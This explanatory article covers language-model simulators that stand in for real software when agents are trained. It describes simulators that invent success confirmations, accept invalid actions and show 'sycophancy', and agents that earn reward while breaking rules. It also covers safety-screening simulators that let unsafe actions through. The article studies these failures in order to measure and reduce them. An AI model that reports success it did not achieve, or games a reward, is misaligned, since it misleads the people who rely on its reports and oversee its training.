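# Lenient transitions and hallucinated success in environments simulated by language models

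## How language models stand in for real environments

A language-model simulator is a language model that imitates a piece of software. An AI agent, usually a second language model, sends it an action such as a shell command, a click or a call to a booking tool, and the simulator writes the response the real software would give. Developers use these simulators mostly to train agents. Researchers often call them "world models". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent chooses the action based on its goal and what it has observed so far.

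The real environment is the actual website, app, tool or game, or an executable copy of it. It is real in the sense that running code produces its responses.

### One step in a real booking system

An airline booking system makes a convenient example, because a well-documented executable copy exists. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, built a test for customer-service agents whose airline half holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in a database. The agent cannot look into the database. It can only call 13 tools, six of which change the data, and each tool is a Python function. (A language model plays the customer, but code answers every tool call, so the booking system itself counts as real.)

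Suppose a customer wants a seat from Chicago to Seattle on 20 May, but the airline has cancelled that flight. The agent calls the booking tool with the customer's ID, the flight number, the date, the passenger's name and a credit card. The tool looks up the flight, finds that its status for that date is not "available", and returns an error message to that effect. It writes nothing to the database, so there is no reservation and no charge. The agent reads the error and can look for another flight.

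The customer and the flight are made up, but the mechanism follows τ-bench. In τ-bench, only flights with the status "available" can be booked, and a payment ID missing from the customer's profile produces "Error: payment not found".

Four terms describe what happened. The *state* is everything the system currently holds to be true, here the contents of the database. The *action* is the tool call. The *response* is the text that comes back, which many papers call the observation. A *transition* is the whole step: a state and an action go in, a new state and a response come out. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write it as

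$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the response and $t$ the number of the step. In the cancelled-flight case the new state equals the old one and the response is an error.

An environment's state can change without the response showing it. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt in a terminal. The terminal may print nothing, but the file is gone, and an attempt to read it twenty steps later must fail with a missing-file error. Anything that imitates the terminal has to infer the change when it happens and keep track of it, because the earlier output doesn't show it.

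The agent repeats this loop of action and response until the task ends. The full run is an *episode*, and at the end a *reward*, usually a single number, records how well the agent did. In τ-bench the reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. An agent that announces a booking without making it scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 after breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

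### How agents learn from episodes

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two usual methods. Developers collect recorded episodes, mostly successful ones, and adjust the agent's parameters to make the recorded actions more probable in the situations where they occurred. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) split each episode at the agent's turns and trained only on the agent's words, using the environment's responses as given context. Those responses need not come from a real environment. In this work, a language model wrote entire episodes in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's turns and the tool responses, after seeing a single example.

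In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts. It acts, receives responses, and gets a reward at the end of each episode. Training then makes the actions in well-rewarded episodes more probable. A simulator that replaces the environment must therefore respond live to whatever the agent tries at each step.

The most common variant for agents is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each task the agent produces a group of complete episodes. Each episode $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the method converts the reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how the episode compares with its siblings:

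$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

with $G$ the size of the group. Say the agent tries a booking task four times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful episode gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the first and lowers it for the others. Two brakes keep the update small: a clip on how much credit a change in probability can earn, and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Older methods such as PPO train a separate network to estimate how good a situation is. As *SAPO* (2026), a paper on a related method, explains, GRPO uses the group's own average as the yardstick and saves the memory and computation that the extra network would need.

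Two properties of this formula matter for simulated training. First, the advantage applies to the whole episode, so every action in a successful episode shares the credit, including actions that did no good. Second, only differences within the group count. If all four attempts score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the attempts were actually wrong.

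*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) keeps the same training procedure but uses a simulator, replacing the true reward with a language model's estimate of the outcome. Training then updates the agent's parameters to increase the estimated reward, which is the same as increasing the true reward only to the extent that the estimates are right.

### Why developers replace the real thing

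In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, a paper from Meta, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list many reasons why real environments are hard to use for reinforcement learning. Training needs a great many episodes, and in real software an episode can take many steps, each requiring computation, with a reward only at the end. Websites change from day to day, which makes the rewards noisy. Some actions are irreversible, such as deleting an item on a live site, and most environments have no reliable reset. This is especially awkward for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Running many copies in parallel usually requires containers or virtual machines, and a lot of engineering.

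In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed a training environment covering 50,011 tools and ruled out the live services because of cost, instability and privacy. Long and colleagues consider systems that outsiders can't copy, such as a company's internal software, because the code and data are unavailable, though logs of past use still exist.

Alibaba's Qwen team built its simulator for coverage and control, and its report, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), states that the purpose is "Not for Cost Reduction". Coverage means simulating professional systems that are proprietary, have no public implementation, or perform operations no one can undo. Control means that a developer can tell the simulator in plain language to throw occasional errors, or to return half a result so that the agent has to ask again. Real systems produce such conditions too rarely to train on. The developer can also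 specify a fictional world. In one of the team's examples, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and an agent searching for facts about them cannot fall back on what it memorised in training.

The two camps disagree less than the slogan suggests, since the coverage argument largely repeats the missing-access argument. The Qwen team has a point about cost, at least for some environments. τ-bench's booking function answers a call with a database lookup, which takes very little compute, whereas a simulator runs a large model over a history that can reach tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The simulator does save the labour of building the booking system. The comparison may well come out differently for a full desktop operating system in a virtual machine.

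This approach assumes, as Chen and colleagues openly state, that agent training does not need perfectly realistic environments, only experience that is diverse, informative and "causally grounded". The last condition matters most. A simulated airline can get its prices and flight numbers wrong and still teach an agent how to book, but if it sells seats on cancelled flights, it misrepresents the link between action and consequence.

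### Three designs

Simulators differ in what they have in front of them when they write a response, and that limits what they can get right.

The simplest design prompts an off-the-shelf general model to act as the environment. Li and colleagues used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At each step, its prompt contained the tool descriptions, the expected response format, the history of the episode and one reference episode. For office tasks, the prompt also included the task and its test data, and instructed the model to check first that the action was on the permitted list with its parameters filled in. For customer-service tasks, the model received the company's rules and a reference conversation. If the reference contained the result of a tool call, the model was to use that result. If not, it was instructed to "Generate reasonable results". In one published case, the agent requested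 a customer profile that was not in the reference, and the model made one up, reasoning that it could fill the unknown fields with plausible data.

The same model set the reward, 0 or 1, after reading the transcript. Its instructions for the office tasks warned against accepting the agent's claim that it had finished the task. But there was no final database to compare with the correct one, as there is in τ-bench, and the simulator had written every tool response in the transcript.

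Long and colleagues' notation for this kind of simulator shows what is missing:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t).$$

The predicted response $\hat{o}$ depends on a description $d$ of the environment, the history $h$ and the action $a$. The real transition depends on the state $s$, which the model is not given, so the model has to guess whatever the description and history leave out.

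Some developers fine-tune the simulator on interactions logged from real systems. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on recorded steps, each with a written explanation of why the action led to the result. The simulator receives the history, the agent's task and a handful of similar past steps, then predicts the next state and the reward. "State" in their paper means the text visible to the agent, such as a list of page elements, not a hidden database. An invalid action is supposed to lead to a failure state and a reward of zero. Yue and colleagues trained their simulator on 241,949 recorded requests and responses, and combined it with fixed rules and a cache.

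Qwen-AgentWorld was trained on more than ten million recorded episodes and uses a more elaborate prompt. The prompt describes the simulator's job and gives the permitted actions, the starting state, some example steps and any special instruction from the developer. The starting state can list installed programs, files or database contents. Later changes appear only in the history, so the model has to reconstruct them from it each time.

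A model can learn from recordings how booking systems generally behave, including how they word their errors. The starting state or the history has to supply facts that recordings can't, such as whether a particular flight is running on 20 May. The Qwen team calls state "the bottleneck" of training in simulation.

**A model that writes on top of a database or program.** In the third design, a database or program keeps track of the environment's state instead of the language model. In the strictest version, code computes the whole transition and the language model at most puts the result into words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes environments in which every tool call becomes a query to a small database. Such transitions are repeatable and can be inspected, but a person or a model has to write the code for each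 environment, and the environment's rules have to be expressible in code.

Long and colleagues' Trace2Env is a looser version for cases where only logs remain. It condenses the logs into a reference on how the environment behaves and keeps a separate record of the current episode's state. At each step, the language model proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. A program tries the changes on a copy, checks them against the rules, and commits them only if they pass. The record is deliberately incomplete, and a missing entry counts as unknown, not as nonexistent. So if nothing has established a flight's status, the language model still has to infer it.

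| Design | Example | Tool description | History | Agent's task | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for customer service; test data for office tasks |
| Trained on recordings | Chen and colleagues | Not a listed input; learned from recordings | Yes | Yes | None |
| Trained on recordings | Qwen-AgentWorld | Yes | Yes | Only if the special instruction includes it | Starting state as text, when supplied |
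| Text on top of stored state | Long and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not a listed input | Yes, updated after each accepted step |

### The same booking, simulated

In the simulated version, a prompted general model answers the call for the Chicago flight. Its prompt describes the booking tool and includes a reference conversation in which a different customer successfully booked a different flight. The history so far doesn't mention that the airline cancelled the Chicago flight. The agent sends the same call as before, with the same flight number, date, passenger and card. The tool exists and no parameter is missing. The simulator confirms the booking and returns a reservation number and the amount charged to the card.

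## What counts as false success, and how it is measured

Confirming a seat on the cancelled Chicago flight involves more than one mistake. The mistakes are worth distinguishing because they mislead an agent in different ways and researchers have measured some much better than others.

The simulator accepted a call that the real booking tool would have rejected. This is an *invalid action accepted*, the clearest kind of lenient transition. A lenient transition is a simulated step in which an action succeeds although the real environment would have rejected it or left its state unchanged. The error can affect later steps because the history now contains a booking. If the agent looks up the customer's reservations, the simulator will probably list one.

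The reservation number is an *invented confirmation*, a message reporting an effect that did not occur in the state. Here it comes with the accepted call, but an invented confirmation can also follow a valid action. Suppose the agent only searches for flights, and the simulator returns the results with a message that it has reserved seat 14C, though no reservation was made.

Now suppose the flight is running and the call is valid, but the airline's payment service times out. The real system would return an error, and the agent would have to find out whether the charge went through before trying again. If the simulator returns a receipt instead, it produces a *skipped error state*. The agent did nothing wrong, but it doesn't get to practise recovering from the error.

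Finally, the customer may want a round trip, but the simulator, or the judge model that scores the episode, marks the task as done after the agent books only the outbound flight. This is *completion declared too early*. The verdict is wrong even though every step before it may have been faithful.

Any of these errors can produce a false success, an episode that counts as completed in simulation although its actions would fail the task in the real environment. But an agent can also recover from an error. If it later drops the cancelled flight and books one that is running, the customer still gets to Seattle.

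### A false precondition and a success message

The first error has a simple formal version. Let $\phi_a(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ meets every condition that the action $a$ requires, and 0 otherwise. For the call to book the cancelled Chicago flight, $\phi$ is 0. When a condition fails, the real tool returns an error and changes nothing:

$$\phi_a(s_t) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} = s_t \ \text{ and } \ o_{t+1} \text{ is an error.}$$

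Write $\text{ok}(\hat{o}) = 1$ if a simulated response reports success. The simulator has accepted an invalid action when

$$\phi_a(s_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ok}(\hat{o}_{t+1}) = 1.$$

In this condition, $s_t$ is the real state. A confirmation can be consistent with everything in the simulator's prompt and still be an error, because the prompt did not include the cancellation.

Whether a response reports success can depend on which part of it is read. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, built a large collection of fictional software tools and had a language model simulate them. In one example, a call uses a regulation number that does not exist. The response has the status PASS and the code 200, which normally means success, but its text is an error message. A program that reads the status would count the call as accepted, while an agent that reads the text would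 not.

Simulators also make many mistakes that don't systematically favour the agent, such as a wrong fare or a departure time that is an hour off. This noise sometimes turns a rejection into an acceptance, but it also turns acceptances into rejections. Excessive strictness is the reverse of leniency, because the simulator returns an error even though $\phi_a(s_t) = 1$. The agent then gets no credit for correct actions and may learn to avoid them, which is a real problem, but strictness doesn't produce false successes.

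Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a simulator accepts invalid calls. If nine in ten test calls are valid, a simulator that accepts every call is right 90% of the time, even though it is wrong about every invalid call.

### Two rates

The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of actions rejected by the real environment that the simulator accepts:

$$\text{FAR} = P(\text{ok}(\hat{o}) = 1 \mid \phi = 0).$$

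The *false-success rate* runs the other way. Of the episodes that succeed in simulation, it is the share that fail in the real environment. Measuring the first requires a stock of actions known to be invalid. Measuring the second requires replay, which means running the simulated action sequences in the real environment to see whether they still work. (The consistency ratio, another replay measure, compares the replayed success rate with what the agent achieves when it works in the real environment directly.)

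The two rates can differ widely. In a made-up set of 1,000 booking tasks, a single call decides each task, and 30% of the calls succeed in the real environment. The simulator reports success for 95% of the real successes and for 40% of the real failures.

| | Really succeed | Really fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator reports success | 285 | 280 | 565 |
| Simulator reports failure | 15 | 420 | 435 |
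| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The simulator shows a success rate of 56.5%, nearly double the true one. The false-acceptance rate is 40%, but the false-success rate is 280/565, or about half. In general, with a real success rate $p$, a share $h$ of real successes that the simulator recognises and a false-acceptance rate $f$,

$$\text{false-success rate} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

In this formula, the false-success rate depends heavily on $p$ as well as on the simulator. With the same simulator, only about 10% of simulated successes are false for an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time, but 89% are false for one that really succeeds 5% of the time. The rate rises as the tasks get harder or the agent gets weaker, which is also where an agent has the most to learn from training.

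The formula also shows that an inflated success rate doesn't prove a simulator is lenient. Symmetric noise that mislabels 20% of successes and 20% of failures turns a real success rate of 30% into 38%, because there are more failures to mislabel than successes. It is a worse mistake to assume that a simulator with an accurate success rate isn't lenient. If a simulator counts 53% of real successes and 20% of real failures as successes, its success rate will be about 30%, which matches the true rate, but nearly half of those successes will be false.

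A developer who only reduces a simulator's optimism can therefore end up with a worse simulator. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a study of simulators for robots, describes an experiment that labelled every altered replay of a robot run as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. Training on these labels mostly lowered the simulator's estimates overall and made it little better at distinguishing successes from failures. Its estimate for actions that really succeed fell to 0.147. On new cases, the gap between its estimates for successes and for failures was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the repair method that the paper proposes.

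### WebWorld's "sycophancy"

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, February 2026) contains the most direct statement that a simulator leans toward success, and it comes from the simulator's own developers. The paper presents a browser simulator from the Qwen team, trained on about a million records that include browsing on live websites. In their closing remarks on limitations, the developers write that WebWorld shows "sycophancy" and generates "overly optimistic outcomes" that cater to the agent's action. They repeat the point in their impact statement and add that the bias could interfere with learning.

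The paper reports that false confirmations occurred but gives no rate, count or example. Developers have little reason to invent a flaw in their own system, so the remark deserves some weight, but the problem could affect one step in five or one in five hundred.

The benchmark in the same paper doesn't fill the gap. For its Factuality Score, GPT-4o compares the predicted page with the real one and gives a score from 0 to 1 depending on whether the action's main effect is present. The largest WebWorld model averages 71.0%, about level with Claude Opus 4.1 at 71.3%. Wrongly predicting a confirmation should lower the score, but so should wrongly predicting an error, so the average doesn't show which mistake is more common. The test pages also come from the same collection process as the training data. That process discards steps in which the action had no visible effect, so clicks that a website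 ignores would hardly ever appear in the test.

The second score could even favor overly optimistic simulations. The judge sees a simulated page next to the real one and picks the more believable. It is told that a believable outcome is a logical and complete consequence of the action. An order confirmation after a click on "Buy" fits that description better than a real page reporting an expired session.

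A direct test for false success must start from actions that really failed. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators that predict video of robots at work, includes such a case. In the real recording, the robot fails to lift a milk carton, and the instruction to the simulator specifies that the lift fails. The video model Wan2.2 still generated a clean grasp and a successful lift. Nothing in the video looked wrong, so a test of visual quality would have missed the error.

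### EnvSimBench: the message and the state

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) checked simulations of software tools against running code, one step at a time. They had GPT-4o-mini work as an agent in executable tool environments, such as a fund manager's portfolio system, and recorded every call with the state before and after it. They then selected 400 steps from these records, across 167 environments.

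The model under test received the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. A program then applied those changes to the old state and compared the result with the real state. Each step received two all-or-nothing scores. *Feedback match* requires the predicted response to equal the real one character for character. *State match* (called Config Match in the paper) requires the resulting state to equal the real one in every field.

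The test covered seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. In the main experiment, all of them ran in non-thinking mode, answering without first writing out their reasoning.

| Kind of step | Samples | Feedback match, lowest to highest model | State match, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call fails | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
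| Call succeeds, nothing changes | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 fields change | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 fields change | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 fields change | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The first row bears directly on leniency. All seven models left the state unchanged on all 20 failing calls, so they do not appear to be lenient.

This result is weak evidence, partly because 20 failing calls is a small sample. A model that wrongly changed the state on one failing call in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. A model that never predicts any change would also score 100% on failing calls, and Liu and colleagues found that many models returned an empty list of changes when a call should have altered five or more fields. The models were also given the true state and the tool's code. In the Chicago example, this would mean seeing both the flight's cancelled status and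 the line of code that checks it, which the prompted simulator lacked. Liu and colleagues say that environments with implicit rules need separate validation.

An unchanged state doesn't guarantee an honest message either. On one failing call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted no change to the state and wrote "Workout scheduled successfully". That is an invented confirmation in its pure form. (Most of this model's poor feedback score on failing calls has a duller cause. It tended to return only the inner text, such as "Security not found", without the data structure that the real tool wraps around it.)

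The same split appeared on a larger scale in a small model that Liu and colleagues trained themselves. One version was trained only on steps in which the state changed. On the 100 steps where nothing should change, it got the state right 96% of the time, but its messages never matched the real tool's. It wrote success messages where the real tool returned an error or a bare acknowledgement. An agent reading them could not tell that its action had failed.

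### Hollow confirmations

The bigger failures in EnvSimBench are on calls that should change the state. On the 300 steps with such calls, the models matched the new state only 10 to 23% of the time. They matched it 36 to 72% of the time when one field changed, but no model got above 4% when five fields changed. The response messages were still fairly good. Across all 300 steps, GLM-5, for example, matched the response 81.7% of the time and the state 21.3% of the time.

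Models often predict the wrong state but the correct message. Liu and colleagues report that when three or more fields change, 50 to 64% of wrong state predictions came with a perfectly correct message. This range covers four of the models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may be too low, because the paper's breakdown for three to six changed fields mostly gives shares between 58 and 90% for these models, with one outlier at 23%.

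A simulator can also confirm a valid action without recording its effect, which is a different error from leniency. Suppose the Chicago flight is running after all and has one seat left. The agent books it, and the simulator returns the correct confirmation but doesn't lower the number of free seats. The agent deserved its success, because the call met every precondition and the real tool would have sent the same message. The error is that the simulator's own record still shows a free seat.

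Hollow confirmations can cause leniency later. If a second customer asks for a seat on the same flight, a simulator working from its faulty record will accept an invalid action by selling the last seat again. EnvSimBench cannot detect this because it starts every step from the true state rather than from the simulator's previous prediction. Whether the agent gains or loses from the error also depends on how the developer computes the reward. A judge that reads only the transcript will find nothing wrong with the booking, while a program that checks the simulator's final record may fail an agent that did everything right.

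For example, when one call in the benchmark verifies a one-time passcode, the real tool updates five fields, including the time of verification. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but none produced the right state. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 each updated the same three fields and missed the other two. Qwen updated all five, but its verification time was about 34 seconds off, so the benchmark scored the state as wrong.

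That last case points to a weakness in the scoring. Some steps were impossible to get right because nobody can tell from the code what the clock will read when the program runs. In a breakdown of six of the models, values of this kind occur in 23 to 28% of the state errors on steps with three or more changes, so they don't explain about three quarters of those errors. A more common problem is a missing side effect. Where a call should have created a new entry, such as a line in a log, the models left it out in 68 to 79% of the failed cases.

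Letting the models reason first raised DeepSeek's state match on state-changing steps from 10 to 19% but barely changed the scores of most other models. With reasoning on, scores ranged from 19 to 24.7%. A larger set of 1,300 steps, with 100 for each number of changed fields from zero to twelve, confirmed that state match drops steeply as more fields change, from 53–81% at one change to 1–6% at five. This set did not add a separate group of failing calls, so the evidence on rejected actions still comes from the original 20.

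### Errors in the strict direction

EnvSimBench also reports models refusing valid calls. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, which the real tool accepted. DeepSeek rejected all three as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another case, DeepSeek refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. The real code contained no such checks, though a sensible database might enforce them.

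Castellani and colleagues counted both lenient and strict errors, and strict errors were far more common in their system. Their simulator first checks each tool call. A program verifies the tool's name, the required parameters and their types, and then a language model looks for subtler problems, such as a conflict with the stored facts about the current task. The language model writes a normal response only if the call passes.

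The test of the simulator used eight to ten calls per tool. Some calls had missing or malformed parameters, some were well formed but broke a documented rule, for instance by naming a record that doesn't exist, and others were valid. A judge model then compared each response with the tool's documentation. The simulator handled 95.9% of the malformed calls correctly, 83.6% of the rule-breaking ones and 82.5% of the valid ones.

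Of the simulator's mistakes, 58.3% were errors invented for valid calls, 31.5% were responses with the right status but the wrong content, and only 10% were acceptances of faulty calls. About 14% of all responses were wrong, so accepted faulty calls made up roughly 1.4% of the total. Castellani and colleagues don't report a false-acceptance rate, but if around half of the test calls were faulty, it would be near 3%. They see the bias toward strictness as a good thing, because a wrongly rejected call triggers a retry, while a wrongly accepted one enters the training data unnoticed.

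This is the best evidence that a language-model simulator need not be lenient, but it is seriously limited because most of these tools have no real version. "Faulty" therefore means "contrary to the documentation", and the test cannot catch a simulator that accepts something only an undocumented rule forbids. The judge seems sound, since 97% of its verdicts were correct on 698 cases with known answers.

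Castellani and colleagues also ran a smaller check against actual code, using 20 tools from the ACEBench benchmark. The simulator matched the real result on 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most mismatches came from the order in which the real tool ran its checks, such as whether it verified the login before or after the parameters. The simulator again started from the same stored facts as the real tools. WebWorld has no such list of facts and rules for the sites it imitates, which may be why its developers noticed the opposite tendency.

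### Simulators that screen actions

Some developers use a web simulator as a safety check. Before the agent clicks, the simulator predicts what will happen, and the prediction helps decide whether the click should go ahead. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) use the term *false-safe future* for a plausible prediction that omits the one fact that should have stopped the action. In their example, a software update comes from an unverified source. The simulator predicts that the update will install successfully, which may well be true, but omits that the source is unverified.

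The SafeWebWorld benchmark has 3,000 test cases, each with a goal, a security policy, a page and a proposed action. The model predicts the outcome and then chooses to execute the action, ask the user or block it. The *false-safe execution rate* is the share of unsafe cases in which it chooses to execute. This is calculated like a false-acceptance rate, but the standard is the security policy rather than what the website would do. A false-safe future can therefore lead to a forbidden action even when, unlike a lenient transition, it predicts the website's behavior entirely correctly.

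The three WebWorld models executed between 3.3 and 7.0% of the unsafe cases. In a smaller comparison on 300 cases, the rates were 11.25% for GPT-5.6 and 12.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Human raters found 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible, but on the same cases those models recovered less than 40% of the evidence that should have determined the outcome.

A low rate of false success may only mean that the simulator is too pessimistic. WebSynthesis, another web simulator, executed only 0.08% of the unsafe cases. It also blocked nearly everything it should have blocked, but it never asked the user in the 409 cases where asking was the right response. Hu and colleagues included 600 safe actions in the test so that a model cannot score well by blocking everything.

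## Why simulators lean toward success

The measurements so far are mixed. WebWorld reports that its simulator was overly optimistic, but the models in EnvSimBench left the state unchanged on every failing call, and Castellani and colleagues' simulator mostly erred by refusing valid calls. So leniency probably depends on how developers build a simulator, and not just on a general tendency of language models. The choices that probably matter are which facts developers give the simulator, what they tell it to do when a fact is missing, which recordings they train it on and how they grade its predictions. Developers describe these choices quite openly, but how much each one contributes to lenient transitions is mostly inference. A few experiments come close to testing it.

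### Guessing what the database holds

A simulator that can't see an airline's database has to guess whether a particular flight is running, because the tool's documentation won't contain the answer. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to imitate thousands of public web services, notes that documentation can't fully capture the logic of the system behind a tool. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives airline reservations as an example of a system whose hidden database can make simulated flights and bookings differ from real ones. The Qwen team reports that *Qwen-AgentWorld* becomes less faithful, and agents gain less from training in it, when the starting state isn't detailed enough.

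Missing state is a documented cause of errors. The most likely reason these errors favour the agent is base rates, though this is an inference. Suppose 90% of well-formed booking calls succeed in the real system, and nothing in the simulator's prompt distinguishes the other 10%. A simulator that always writes the most probable response will confirm every call, including all those that should fail, so its false-acceptance rate is 100%.

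A simulator that samples responses in proportion to their probability does a little better, rejecting one call in ten. Its overall success rate of 90% looks perfectly accurate, but it rejects calls at random, so it still accepts 90% of the invalid ones.

Real simulators usually fall between these two cases, depending on a setting called temperature. Guo and colleagues ran every simulator in their main test at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. The Qwen team used 0.6 in its benchmark, which still favours the likelier words. If a single word decided between a confirmation and an error, a 90% chance of success would become

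$$\frac{0.9^{1/0.6}}{0.9^{1/0.6} + 0.1^{1/0.6}} \approx 0.975.$$

A simulator that guesses outcomes from the base rate will also be too strict where most calls fail. The base rate depends on the agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that 43.2% of the actions chosen by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, were invalid in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A simulator that takes its base rate from a competent agent's logs would therefore be most lenient with a weak agent, the kind that developers want to train.

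EnvSimBench fits this explanation, since its models were given the full state and the tool's code. But it didn't run the same failing calls without the state, so it can't show that the state made the difference.

### Prompts that rule out "not found"

Some simulators are lenient because their instructions require it. Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task with simulated tools. One language model checks each call, another writes the tool's response, a third tracks the task's state, and a judge decides whether the plan worked. If it did, the agent receives the plan as guidance for doing the task with real tools.

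When an agent looks up a record that is missing from the stored state, the prompt for writing responses requires the model to "synthesize realistic, schema-compliant values" instead of returning a not-found error. Calls that create, change or delete something succeed by default, unless success would contradict an earlier response. The prompt also forbids the model to invent constraints beyond the tool's definition and the stored state.

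Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation but mistypes its number. The real system would find no such reservation, and a good agent would ask the customer to check the number. Under Gecko's rules, the lookup returns a made-up reservation with a passenger and a flight. In the mode meant for invented data, the state-tracking model then stores this reservation as ground truth. The cancellation succeeds because it is consistent with the earlier responses, even though the reservation never existed.

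The rule probably exists because Gecko builds its starting state from the task description and the tool definitions, so the state holds only a tiny part of what a real airline's database would. A reservation's absence from that state is almost no evidence that the reservation doesn't exist. A simulator that answered "not found" in such cases would block most legitimate tasks at the first lookup, and the agent would have nothing to rehearse. The ban on invented constraints also makes sense, because it guards against the kind of invented errors that EnvSimBench and Castellani and colleagues found.

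As a result, an agent can't learn from Gecko what to do when a record doesn't exist. Li and colleagues instruct the simulator to generate reasonable results where the reference conversation has none, which carries a milder version of the same risk.

In Gecko, the model that checks a call's arguments is similarly instructed to treat an argument as valid when uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested this check with three different models. All three accepted every correct call and caught every formal error, such as a missing parameter, but they caught only 63 to 71% of the errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects a stock ticker. Every mistake was therefore a faulty call that got through, as one would expect from the instruction. Measuring how much the instruction contributes would require a run without it.

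In a second test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the simulated responses make failed plans look successful. They took GPT-4o's solutions to multi-step tasks from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark whose official evaluator labels each solution a success or a failure. A judge model then read the same solutions with either the real tools' responses or Gecko's simulated ones.

With real responses, the judge recognised 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. With Gecko's simulated responses, it still recognised 87.5% of the failures, a share that should have dropped if the simulation had disguised failures. It recognised fewer of the successes, 91.3%, so the simulation made the judge stricter.

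This is evidence against the worry, but it may not apply to the not-found rule. An agent can fail such a task by moving the wrong file even if all its calls are valid. The rule should matter most in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because the agent can't see the database there. For those tasks, Zhang and colleagues had Gecko run the six read-only tools, out of 12 airline tools, against the benchmark's own database instead of simulating the lookups.

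When an agent is rehearsing a plan, a false success in the simulator does limited damage because the agent encounters the real error when it carries out the plan. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using Gecko as an environment for reinforcement learning, where the agent might never encounter that error.

### Recordings with the failures taken out

A simulator trained on recordings learns from them how often real systems refuse requests. Real logs contain plenty of failures, but developers remove many of them before training, usually for good reasons.

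The Qwen team excludes website, phone and desktop recordings that contain HTTP errors or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots). The team says these failures disrupt the causal link between an action and what follows. For example, if a page fails to load after a click, the recording doesn't show what the button does. The team also discards tool and coding episodes in which the agent called a tool that wasn't on its list of available tools.

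Agents often get stuck in a loop of writing invalid output, getting an error and trying again. The team skips these loops but carries the state forward, so that the next valid step still has the right history. For graphical interfaces, it also removes steps in which the screen didn't change. Slow software causes most of these steps, and the team argues that they would teach the simulator to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does.

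Any link from these filters to optimism is an inference, though a straightforward one. A click on a greyed-out button also leaves the screen unchanged, a call to a tool that doesn't exist should produce an error, and a loop of errors contains many failed actions. Once these examples are removed, nearly every click in the recordings has an effect, and a simulator trained on them may learn to predict one. However, the Qwen team's data also includes public logs with rare API errors, and some of its training prompts specify a failure, such as a disk that fills up during an installation.

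Keeping all the failures in the training data can make the agent worse. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* describes RWML, a method that trains an agent to predict the environment's next response before it learns to do tasks. The training steps came from a small model's own attempts in ALFWorld. An agent trained on all of these steps later completed 3.1% of tasks similar to those in training, compared with 16.2% for a model without any such training. Dropping most of the easily predicted steps raised the figure to 34.4%.

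They traced the collapse to invalid actions by repeating the experiment with scripted episodes that contained none. With these episodes, the agent reached 22.0% without the filter and 26.5% with it. So removing some of the failures worked better than starting from episodes without any, although the two sets of episodes surely differed in other ways.

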